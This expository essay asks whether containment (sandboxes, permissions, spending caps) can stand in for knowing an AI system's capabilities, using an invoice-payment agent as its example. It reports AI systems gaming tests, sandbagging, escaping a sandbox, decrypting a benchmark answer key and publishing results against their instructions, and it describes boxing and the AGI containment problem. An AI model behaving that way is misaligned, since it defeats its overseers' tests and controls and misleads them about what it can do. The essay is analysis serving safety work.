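# Can containment substitute for knowing what an AI system will be able to do?

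## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Containment, in AI safety, means limiting what an AI system can reach and affect, using barriers that do not rely on the system's cooperation. People are interested in it largely because nobody can fully predict what a new AI system will be able to do, and tests can miss abilities it already has. For example, suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle its supplier invoices. The agent reads the accounts mailbox, matches each invoice to an order, enters it in the ledger and pays it. It runs on a general-purpose language model from another firm, which can also write software, draft letters in any style and reason about how banks work. The company's owner did not need these other abilities and has no list of them.

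The owner can try to find out what the agent can do, by running tests or relying on the developer's, and then decide whether to trust it with the bank account. Or the owner can leave that question open and limit what the agent can touch, for example by letting it read email but not send it, restricting it to approved suppliers, or setting a cap at the bank. If the bank enforces a cap of $10,000 a day, the agent cannot lose the company more than that each day through that account, however able it turns out to be.

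Companies already run agents of this sort. Smith's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* reported in October 2026 that Visa was piloting agents that start and complete business payments without human authentication. The agent from BILL, one of Visa's partners, carries a digital stand-in for the customer's payment details and instructions on what to pay and how. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reports that an agent from Coupa, which sells purchasing software, assembled 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks of production. Unlike Visa's agents, it cannot complete a payment itself, because a person or a separate system must approve the release before any money moves.

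### Three strengths of the claim

Can limiting access take the place of finding out what the agent can do? People who say yes may mean rather different things.

The replacement claim is that good enough containment makes it unnecessary to know what a system is capable of. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a narrower version of this claim about credentials (passwords and keys). *How we contain Claude across products* argues that if credentials never enter the agent's closed environment, they cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model itself. This is true however capable the agent is, as long as the barrier holds, but it only rules out leaks. If a separate payment service keeps the bank key, the invoice agent cannot leak the key, but it can still ask the service to pay the wrong supplier. The same article counts model capability as an important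 factor in the total risk of deploying an agent, so Anthropic does not extend the argument to whole systems.

The more modest reduction claim is that containment reduces how much one must know about a system's abilities. If the invoice agent cannot send mail, its owner need not find out how persuasively it writes to strangers, but must still ask whether it could get round the restriction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, make a similar argument about loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They propose controlling where a system is used and what it may access, which would "largely" sidestep the uncertainty about what it can do. Some knowledge of its abilities still seems necessary, because their guidance also asks decision-makers to consider every action that a given kind of access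 could enable.

The stopgap claim is that containment is the best measure available until people know more. Stix and colleagues hold something like this view. They call a framework built on capabilities "intuitive and ideal" but not yet usable, because researchers disagree about which capabilities matter, what smaller abilities make them up, and at what level they become dangerous. They also expect limits on access to work less well in the longer run, as the rewards for granting access grow and more advanced systems perhaps learn to get round the limits. A stopgap is attractive because policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the "evidence dilemma."

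The replacement claim implies the reduction claim, since needing to know nothing is one way of needing to know less. The stopgap claim is logically separate from both. It could be true even if containment only slightly reduced what the owner needs to know, as long as every alternative was worse, and a large reduction would not make it true if another option, such as keeping the agent out of the bank account altogether, were better. The replacement claim is by far the easiest to refute, because it is false if the owner must know even one fact about the agent's abilities in order to choose or trust the barrier.

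The difference between the two claims would affect what evidence a safety case needs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases for AI as a goal to work towards, and says they are harder to make rigorous than those for aviation or nuclear power, partly because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. If the replacement claim is right, the invoice agent's owner can base the safety case on the barriers alone, despite that complexity. If only the reduction claim is right, the owner also needs evidence about the abilities relevant to those barriers.

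### Models, agents and sandboxes

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. The model is the program that turns inputs into outputs, usually after learning from data. The system is the model plus the parts around it, such as a user interface or a content filter. The same glossary defines an AI agent as something that plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The invoice agent is therefore a model plus a mailbox connection, a ledger and a payment tool. Containment limits the agent's connections without changing the model.

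Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power, and the boundary can shift with tools, permissions and operating environments as well as with technical progress. Under this definition, a model's connections can help determine whether a system counts as frontier AI. That makes sense for someone interested in consequences, but it blurs a distinction the replacement claim depends on, between what a system can do and what it can reach.

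A sandbox is a closed computing environment that restricts a program's files, network, credentials and other resources. The glossary entry *Sandbox*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects several definitions. One, from 2000, describes an untrusted application that runs with only essential permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. In another, the sandbox blocks software from every system resource except those it is authorised to use. Engineers call this rule default deny. For the invoice agent, the restrictions might look like this.

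| Resource | What the agent needs | What a sandbox can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Connections to the mailbox, ledger and payment service | Every other address on the internet |
| Files | The folder of invoices and orders | Payroll, contracts, the agent's own settings |
| Running code | Perhaps a fixed tool for sums | Programs that the agent writes itself |
| Credentials | None, if a separate service holds the bank key | Keys that open other accounts |
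| Computing power | Enough for the day's invoices | Extra copies of the agent, long-running jobs |
| Messages to people | Queries to one clerk | Mail to suppliers, other staff or strangers |

The security definitions apply poorly to messages sent to people. A sandbox can block mail to strangers, but it can't control what the clerk does after reading a permitted query.

Some familiar safeguards are not containment. An instruction in the agent's prompt never to pay more than $5,000 works only if the agent follows it. A clerk who watches the agent and approves each step is supervising it, and Anthropic has found that kind of supervision fallible. Users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw, and looked at each less carefully as the number of requests grew. Coupa's final approval combines containment with supervision. The agent cannot release the money itself,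 which is containment, but how much the human approval helps depends on how carefully the person checks.

OpenAI describes its own security measures in nearly the same terms as the definition above, as limits on what AI systems can access or affect. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, puts the research stage under the heading of sandboxed environments. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that an incident in July 2026 had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

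### Capability, propensity, affordance and permission

A system's capabilities are what it can do under favourable conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. Stix and colleagues take favourable conditions to mean sufficient resources and the best possible elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training used to bring out what a model can do. The invoice agent may be able to write a flawless letter in a supplier's name. If it can, that is one of its capabilities, even though its records contain no such letter because nobody has asked for one.

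*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a stricter philosophical account, in which a machine-learning system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Both conditions are hard to apply to a question about harm. It is unclear what counts as trying for a program. The reliability condition also excludes an agent that could get a false invoice past the checks once in a hundred attempts. If that agent handles thousands of invoices, it has many chances to succeed, so its owner has reason to care about what it can do even occasionally.

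Propensity is what a system tends to do in actual use. For example, the invoice agent might usually guess a missing order number instead of asking for it. A month of records will show that habit, but may not show that the agent could have written the letter. Prompts and training can change propensity a great deal, but according to Anthropic, defences of this kind shape what an agent tends to do without determining what it could do. A good record on ordinary invoices is also limited evidence of how the agent will handle strange ones, such as an invoice in which an attacker has hidden instructions to the agent.

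An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the environment through which a system can act. The mailbox and the connection to the bank are both affordances. A system may be skilled enough to correspond with people, but as Stix and colleagues point out, it cannot do so by email without the technical means to send and receive messages.

A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way, such as reading mail but not sending it. It is no use without the affordance: leave to pay by card means nothing to an agent with no card. Permissions can also be much finer than "read" and "send". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets them at five levels, which fit the invoice agent well:

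- which tools the agent sees, so that it might have a payment tool but no tool for adding suppliers;
- whether the present step calls for the tool, so that payment becomes possible only after an invoice matches an order;
- the details of the action, including recipient and amount;
- how much data comes back, so that the agent might see only the last digits of a supplier's account number;
- what the agent may pass on, so that a helper agent which reads scanned invoices gets no power to pay.

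A restriction contains an AI agent only if something other than the agent enforces it. For example, a spending limit is a barrier when the bank's software enforces it, but not when it is only written in a policy document.

Permissions can also be riskier in combination than they are separately. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) says the biggest risk of finance agents is their authority, rather than any tendency to make things up. A single agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments can undo controls that companies built over decades. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) makes the general point that each permission in a chain may look harmless to a reviewer who checks it alone, while the whole chain carries a risk that no such check would find.

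The owner has to infer a system's capabilities and propensities from tests and records. Affordances and permissions are part of the system's surroundings, which the owner can set and, at least in principle, list. Much of the appeal of containment comes from this difference.

### Where the idea comes from, and other uses of its words

The idea comes partly from computer security, where engineers in the 1970s formalised the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* describes the principle as a durable basis for controlling people and ordinary software, but as harder to apply to agents, which can chain and delegate actions across many systems. In 1973 Butler Lampson used the term "confinement problem" for the difficulty of stopping a program from leaking the data it works on. The idea also comes from a debate about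 "boxing", which means keeping a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than people on an isolated computer with few channels in or out. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that such confinement was intrinsically impractical, because a mind that thought vastly faster than its keepers could in time give them advice that would incidentally set it free. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how people might confine and use an "oracle", a system that only answers questions. Bostrom later recommended such limits only as a supplement to giving the machine the right goals.

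Several of these words have other common meanings. A regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed, and it need not restrict what any program can reach. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses "containment" in *The Coming Wave* (2023) to mean society's power to control, slow or halt a technology as it spreads. Containment in that sense concerns whole industries and states, and the owner of one invoice agent could solve the access problem completely without addressing it.

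The word "capability" is the most likely to mislead, because in computer security it can mean almost the opposite of what it means in AI research. There, a capability is a token that lets its holder use a particular resource, so the word refers to access. Anthropic uses this sense when it calls a list of approved internet addresses a "capability grant", because approving an address gives the agent every function it can reach there. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) also uses the word for access. It treats the tools visible to an agent as the agent's standing authority and proposes showing high-risk tools only when the task and an authorisation call for them. Minimising capability in this sense doesn't change what the model is able to do.

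## How much can be known about an AI system's capabilities?

The case for containment starts from the fact that nobody knows everything an AI system can do. If somebody did, the owner of the invoice agent could check a list of its abilities for anything alarming and perhaps skip most of the barriers. Such a list might come from the developer, who could try to predict a model's abilities before training it, from testers who examine the finished model, or from people who use it after release. Each group knows a good deal about what the model can do, but they miss different things.

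### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next. Developers measure the model's predictions by its loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss means better predictions.

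The loss falls very regularly as models grow. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes the scaling laws that relate it to the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Each is a power law. For computation C, the simplest version is L = a × C^(−b), where researchers fit the constants a and b to the results of smaller models. If b is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 11%. Model size, data and computation have to grow together, since a shortage of one limits the gains from the others, and the loss can never fall below a minimum set by the unpredictability of text itself. Within those limits, the laws fit well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that loss curves follow the pattern across more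 than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train a few small models, extend the fitted curve, and know roughly what loss a much larger model will reach.

But the owner of the invoice agent wants to know whether it can match a badly scanned invoice to an order, or write a convincing letter in a supplier's name. Loss is an average over all text, so it reveals little about either ability. Ganguli and colleagues compare the difference between overall loss and specific abilities to the difference between seasonal averages and daily weather. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, so the model's ability at that task can change quickly while the average changes slowly.

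### The emergence debate

Accuracy on arithmetic, for example, jumped with model size in GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI described in 2020. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80% right. Ganguli and colleagues report a similar jump for Gopher, a DeepMind family, on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing would give 25%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

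Wei and colleagues collected cases like these from published results and plotted each model's score against the computation used to train it. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In their eight main examples, scores stay near chance over a wide range of scale and then climb well above it. The scale at which the climb starts varies by model family. Scores on three-digit addition and similar sums began to climb at about 2 × 10^22 training operations in GPT-3, but at about 10^23 in Google's LaMDA.

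One of the eight tasks, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how badly even well-informed people could misjudge what later models would be able to do. GPT-3's developers had seen no improvement on it as their models grew, and the largest did no better than chance when given a single worked example. The developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Google later trained PaLM, which kept the general design and had 540 billion parameters, and it scored well above chance.

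Wei and colleagues conclude from their definition that nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. That conclusion concerns the extrapolation of a particular score, and critics replied that researchers had chosen the wrong one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the apparent jumps in ability might be a mirage. All-or-nothing measures, such as whether an answer matches exactly, rise sharply as models grow, while the probability that the same models assign to the right tokens follows a smooth and predictable curve.

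Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

A series of models that improves steadily from 0.50 to 0.80 looks nearly useless for most of that range. A further gain of 0.15, to 0.95, then takes it from occasional success to success more often than not, without any sudden change inside the models.

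Wei and colleagues measured the loss on six tasks where scores appeared to jump, and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance. A developer who had watched the loss would have known that something was changing. But Wei and colleagues add that this doesn't explain why the scores jump or let anyone predict the scale at which they will.

The ten-step model suggests why the second problem is hard. A forecast that the next model will get each step right with probability 0.90, give or take 0.05, is fairly good, but it implies that the whole answer will be right between 20% and 60% of the time. The range gets wider with more steps. Over a hundred steps, a per-step probability of 0.95 gives a success rate of less than 1%, while 0.99 gives 37%. The forecaster must also know how many steps the task has and whether the model can notice a mistake and go back, because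 the formula no longer applies if it can.

Changing the metric also doesn't help much if the harm itself is all-or-nothing. If a fraud takes ten steps, the victim loses no money until the tenth succeeds. Partial credit for the first nine steps is useful to a researcher who wants early warning, but all-or-nothing scoring is often the right measure for questions about harm.

Metrics don't explain every case, either. Wei and colleagues point out that jumps also appear on classification tasks, where the model picks one of a few answers and doesn't have to get a long string exactly right. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a clearer counterexample, an artificial task called the retrieval problem. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, needs a minimum number of successive processing layers to solve the problem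 at a given difficulty. No choice of score will make the ability appear gradually below that number. This proves that real thresholds can exist, although it doesn't show that they caused the jumps in GPT-3 or Gopher. It is also a slightly odd example of unpredictability, because anyone who understood the task well enough could work out the threshold in advance. Nobody has that kind of understanding of tasks such as forging a letter or planning a fraud.

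### How well can anyone predict abilities now?

The debate over emergence mostly concerned models from 2022 and earlier. Prediction methods have improved since, and there is better evidence on how often the simple ones fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), a model's score followed its loss closely enough for a straight line to predict it after a simple transformation. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

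The same paper compares ten tasks that two research teams had both used. The trends differed on three of them, where the teams had made different choices about details such as model architecture and the number of answers to choose from. On one test of everyday reasoning, one team's results followed a clean curve and the other's went up and down. So a forecaster cannot safely assume that a trend from someone else's experiment will hold in their own. Lourie and colleagues say that they describe current practice, and that better techniques may overcome these difficulties.

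One such technique replaces the formula with a neural network. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains the network to extend a model's accuracy curve, using the part already observed and the model's losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its accuracy predictions had a mean error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curve, and it also worked for model families and tasks it had not seen. Some error may be unavoidable, because a model's score varies between the last few saved versions of a training run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats this variation as a lower limit on the error of any prediction. In its tests on 30 tasks for a 13-billion-parameter model, scores on some single tasks, such as short factual questions, were easier to predict than averages over many tasks.

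Predictions with an average error of two percent are accurate enough for many purposes, but the average could hide a large miss on the one task where performance jumps. More importantly, the method needs an existing test on which the model has already begun to score. A developer can use it to predict how scores on invoice matching will continue, but not to predict abilities for which there are no scores yet.

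These forecasts also assume that developers keep training models in much the same way, because the constants in a scaling law apply only to one training method. Recently, developers have changed their methods. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from raw text. But pretraining loss does not measure what the model gains in a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practises on problems and training rewards its successes. Kaplan's published figures, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), illustrate this. The capability score below is Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

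| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss in different ways, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of OpenAI's models but a lower capability score than o1 and o3. The three Claude models have the same loss, but their capability scores differ by more than ten points.

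The computation used in training is an even worse guide to what a model can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold that laws in California and New York use to define a frontier model. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. If so, a developer with no limits on its research might stay at the frontier without crossing that threshold in any single training run.

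Forecasts based on overall progress from year to year can also be unreliable, because the trends have changed sharply more than once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and tests on a single numerical scale and uses it to forecast future capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on one such scale grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found a larger change across 13 OpenAI models. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong, although the change did not contradict any scaling law,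 since these laws relate loss to resources rather than dates.

People close to AI development did not foresee how much it would speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

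What models will become able to do is harder to foresee than how much they will improve, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has acknowledged. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers should adopt loss as a shared yardstick. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities he associates with different losses. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gave to the right token rose from about 40% to about 47%. It would be hard to guess from that change that it separates a capable chatbot from a system that resolves long-standing open problems.

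Some of the difference surely comes from the second stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz grants that loss fell as performance in mathematics jumped, but doubts that the lower loss caused the jump. This disagreement affects how useful loss is as a measure, but in either case it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would arrive when. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today."

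### What tests leave open

Once a model exists, testers can try it on a task. A single success shows that it can do the task, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the European think tank CFG, gives the example of testing whether a model can lie. One lie in a hundred tests is strong evidence that it can, while no lies in a hundred tests shows only that it did not lie in those situations.

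If a system fails a test a hundred times in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%. If the invoice agent could get a false invoice past the checks in 1% of attempts, a hundred tests would miss this ability 37% of the time, yet 2,000 attempts in actual use would produce about twenty successes. More tests would reduce this uncertainty, but only for situations like those tested.

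The list of things to test is incomplete. CFG compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who do not know how many eggs there are. Reading the program instead of running it does not solve the problem in general, because a theorem in computer science rules out any procedure that decides for every possible program whether it will do harm.

A low score can also have causes other than a lack of ability. The most common is probably weak elicitation, meaning that the testers used a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or gave up too early. More effort can fix this, but testers can't be sure they have done enough, because a prompt they haven't tried might produce a higher score.

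A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Pachocki expects this awareness to grow and current methods of auditing models' behaviour to degrade further. It already makes Anthropic's results harder to interpret. 机器之心 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored best of four related models in an automated audit of misbehaviour but also showed the most awareness of being evaluated. Either better conduct or better recognition of tests could explain its score. If the invoice agent recognised its trial month as a test, it might behave carefully during that month and differently afterwards.

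For capability tests, the corresponding worry is that a model will deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that recognised a test, and whose training had given it some reason to score low, could fail on purpose. Extra prompting might not help, because the model could hold back on those prompts too. However often this happens, a tester who can't rule it out has to treat a low score as a lower bound on ability, as with weak elicitation. Tests also sometimes overestimate ability, for instance when a model has seen the answers during training, but an overestimate only leads an owner to be too careful.

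Very capable models create a different measurement problem because existing tests become too easy for them. METR estimates the length of the programming tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a person. In early 2026 it put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures to help it estimate an upper limit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Testers are therefore least certain about the newest models, even though people most need to know the limits of those models.

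In 2026, OpenAI's existing evaluations failed to flag problems that appeared once staff began using a new model. The general-purpose model was built to work on its own for very long periods, and it disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened during limited, monitored internal use. In one case, the model published results on a public site although its instructions were to post them only internally. The restrictions on outside access had been adequate only for models that stopped when something blocked them. In another, a safeguard that judged each action separately missed a sequence of actions whose purpose was not acceptable. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole sessions. It restored limited access after replaying some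 of the earlier situations and finding that the new safeguards missed only low-severity cases.

Much of this behavior reflected propensity rather than a newly revealed capability. Earlier models tended to give up when they met a restriction, and this one kept trying for an hour. But propensity and capability are hard to separate. A model that stops trying leaves no evidence about what it could have done, so tests of the earlier models could not show whether they would have found a way out if they had persisted. A lack of ability also played a part. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember improved their conduct. Predicting what the invoice agent will do over a month would require knowing about its persistence and memory as well as its skill, and a ten-minute test measures none of them over the relevant period.

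This is a problem for company policies that require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, because an ability that the tests miss won't trigger those safeguards. But testing did not fail altogether. OpenAI expected its tests to be incomplete, so it limited access at first and watched closely, and the problems were found while few people were using the model.

### Abilities found after release

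Releasing a model lets many more people explore what it can do. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, and CFG quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a developer must deploy a model to a million people to discover some of its abilities. Users bring problems that no tester thought of. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on a version of GPT-3. Players found that they could get it to discuss any subject with the right inputs, so a product designed for one purpose gave them access to nearly everything the underlying model could do. The invoice agent's model likewise keeps its other abilities, even though the agent's job is narrow.

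Some discoveries are better ways to use a model that has not changed. The most important example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues list several such techniques, including two published in 2022 that worked on GPT-3, a model from 2020. Anyone who had measured GPT-3's reasoning in the meantime would have underestimated what it could do with the right prompt.

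Whether a technique helps can depend on the model's size. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only for models of roughly 100 billion parameters. Training on tasks phrased as instructions made an 8-billion-parameter model worse but improved a 68-billion-parameter model, although other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different type. A team that tried either method on a small model might reasonably have dropped it as useless.

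Tools change what a system can do more obviously. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model without access to external memory may need to be very large to answer questions across a wide range of subjects. A smaller model that can search a library does not need to store its contents. Similarly, an invoice agent that makes mistakes in long sums becomes reliable at them once it has a calculator. Under the definition of capability used here, these tools add to the system's capabilities but not the model's. Tests of the model alone would not show the change, and earlier tests of the system are out of date as soon as the owner adds a tool or the supplier swaps in a new model under the old name.

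Further training can add still more capabilities. Ganguli and colleagues note that letting customers train a model on new data greatly widens what it can do and makes its behaviour harder to predict. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can at least see who is training it further, but nobody can see this once the model's files are public.

### Unknown in degree and unknown in kind

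People who say that AI capabilities are unpredictable often conflate two kinds of ignorance. An ability is unknown in degree when people can name it but are unsure how strong it is or will be. For example, people are unsure what share of invoices next year's agent will match correctly, and the length of task that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete was uncertain in the same way. An ability is unknown in kind when nobody has thought to name it. Pachocki's remark that OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities is about this second kind.

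Uncertainty about how well an AI system will perform a given task is shrinking. The better forecasting methods are off by a few percent on average for ordinary benchmarks, and testers can always run more trials. There were some early signs of even the well-known jumps in capability. GPT-3 scored 8% on three-digit addition at an intermediate size and 80% at a size thirteen times larger, and on several tasks where scores jumped, the loss improved first. A developer who tests an intermediate model and treats an 8% success rate as a warning need not be surprised by the large one. But the warning only helps if somebody is running the right test and the next model is not as big a step up in size as it was for GPT-3.

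For many decisions this is good enough. A company choosing an invoice agent mainly needs to know its error rate on invoices like the company's own, and a month's trial will measure that fairly well. An investor deciding whether to pay for a larger model needs to know that it will be better on the whole, which scaling laws predict well. Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws make such investments much less risky, and in a small experiment they found that language models became steadily better at recommending products as they grew. In these cases the harm from a wrong forecast is roughly proportional to the size of the error. If the agent matches 93% of invoices when the forecast was 95%, a clerk has a little more work to do.

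An owner can know something even about abilities that nobody has identified. Skills tend to improve together, so a model's overall level gives some idea of what else it can probably do. An owner can also identify harms without identifying the abilities that could cause them. For example, there may be many ways to get money out of the company's account, including some that nobody has imagined, but they all end in a payment that should not have happened.

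Prediction is much weaker where a single success is enough to do serious damage. A forecast with an average error of two percent can't establish whether the agent could get past a control once in ten thousand attempts, perhaps by a method that no test covers. That depends on the best the system could ever do, while forecasts and tests mostly show what it typically does. So nobody can fully know a system's capabilities, but how much that matters depends on the decision. The owner can judge whether the agent is good at its job without being able to rule out that it could also misuse the company's money.

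## How does the argument run from ignorance to containment?

People who favour containment think the owner of the invoice agent can act sensibly in spite of this ignorance, by deciding what the agent may touch. They rarely write the argument out in steps, but in the terms they use it goes roughly like this:

1. Before a system is in use, nobody can establish everything it is able to do.
2. Some of the abilities that nobody has established could cause serious harm.
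3. A system can use an ability only through the affordances and permissions it has.
4. People can choose and enforce those affordances and permissions without first establishing what the system can do.
5. At some level of access, the system is still useful and the harm it could do is tolerable, whatever its abilities turn out to be.
6. People who run a system should keep the harm it could do tolerable.

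Conclusion: people who do not know what a system can do should give it access at that level and no higher.

The evidence that some abilities stay hidden is fairly strong, and it would be odd to assume that all the hidden ones are harmless. The claim that abilities work only through access is close to true by definition. Access here includes the clerk who reads the agent's queries as well as the mailbox. This broad definition makes the claim safer, but it also gives the owner more kinds of access to list. The argument also has to require that the system stay useful, because otherwise the owner could satisfy it by switching the agent off. The duty to keep possible harm tolerable concerns the worst case, so an owner who cared only about average losses might reject it. Most of the dispute is about whether people can set limits without knowing the system's abilities, and whether any useful level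 of access is tolerable whatever those abilities are.

### Containers for testing

Babcock began the talk *The AGI Containment Problem* by asking what developers should do with a newly built, untested artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as able as a person at most mental tasks. In the 2016 paper that the talk was based on, Babcock and two colleagues argued that even testing the system, the obvious next step, might be unsafe. It could tamper with the tests, copy itself to other computers, or talk its developers into doing something dangerous.

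*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) relies on a theory of "basic AI drives", according to which an advanced system with almost any goal will tend to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources, because all of these help it achieve the goal. If its developers would shut down or alter a system that failed a safety test, the system would then have a reason to pass dishonestly. The developers would need the test to learn whether the system is safe, but they could not trust the test until they knew the system was safe. Barriers that do not depend on the system's motives would avoid this problem.

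Many of the features these researchers want in a container therefore protect the test as well as the outside world. Babcock's list includes accurate logs, reliable alarms, runs that developers can repeat exactly, and a reset that leaves nothing behind. Disconnecting the computer from the internet provides none of these. A comparable arrangement for the invoice agent would be a trial month on a copy of the ledger, with a simulated bank and records the agent cannot edit.

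The theory of drives is speculative, and Babcock and colleagues don't depend on it entirely. They suggest that even if it is false, it may still give an upper bound on how hard the problem is. There is now better evidence that tests can mislead than that AI systems have these drives. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark in order to decrypt its answer key. None of this requires a drive for self-preservation. The models were apparently just trying to complete their tasks, but a tester who trusted the scores would still have been misled.

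Babcock and colleagues see containment as a stopgap, "not a long-term solution", and hope it will give researchers time to develop systems that learn what people value and accept correction. A system with both properties would not need a container, but they think developers are very unlikely to build one correctly on the first try. How much time containment gives researchers depends partly on how abilities grow. If abilities grow gradually, researchers can learn about them by experiment along the way, but if a system begins to improve itself rapidly, there may be little time to learn anything.

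They use containment to find out what a system is like, so they do not treat it as a substitute for knowing what the system will be able to do. They also ask for research to set upper and lower bounds on how well an AGI could find security flaws, which would help developers decide how strong a container they need.

### From capability thresholds to access

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, November 2025) makes the argument more fully, and for systems in use. It is written for officials and others who have to make decisions before the science is settled. It gives three reasons why capability thresholds can't yet be used for loss of control.

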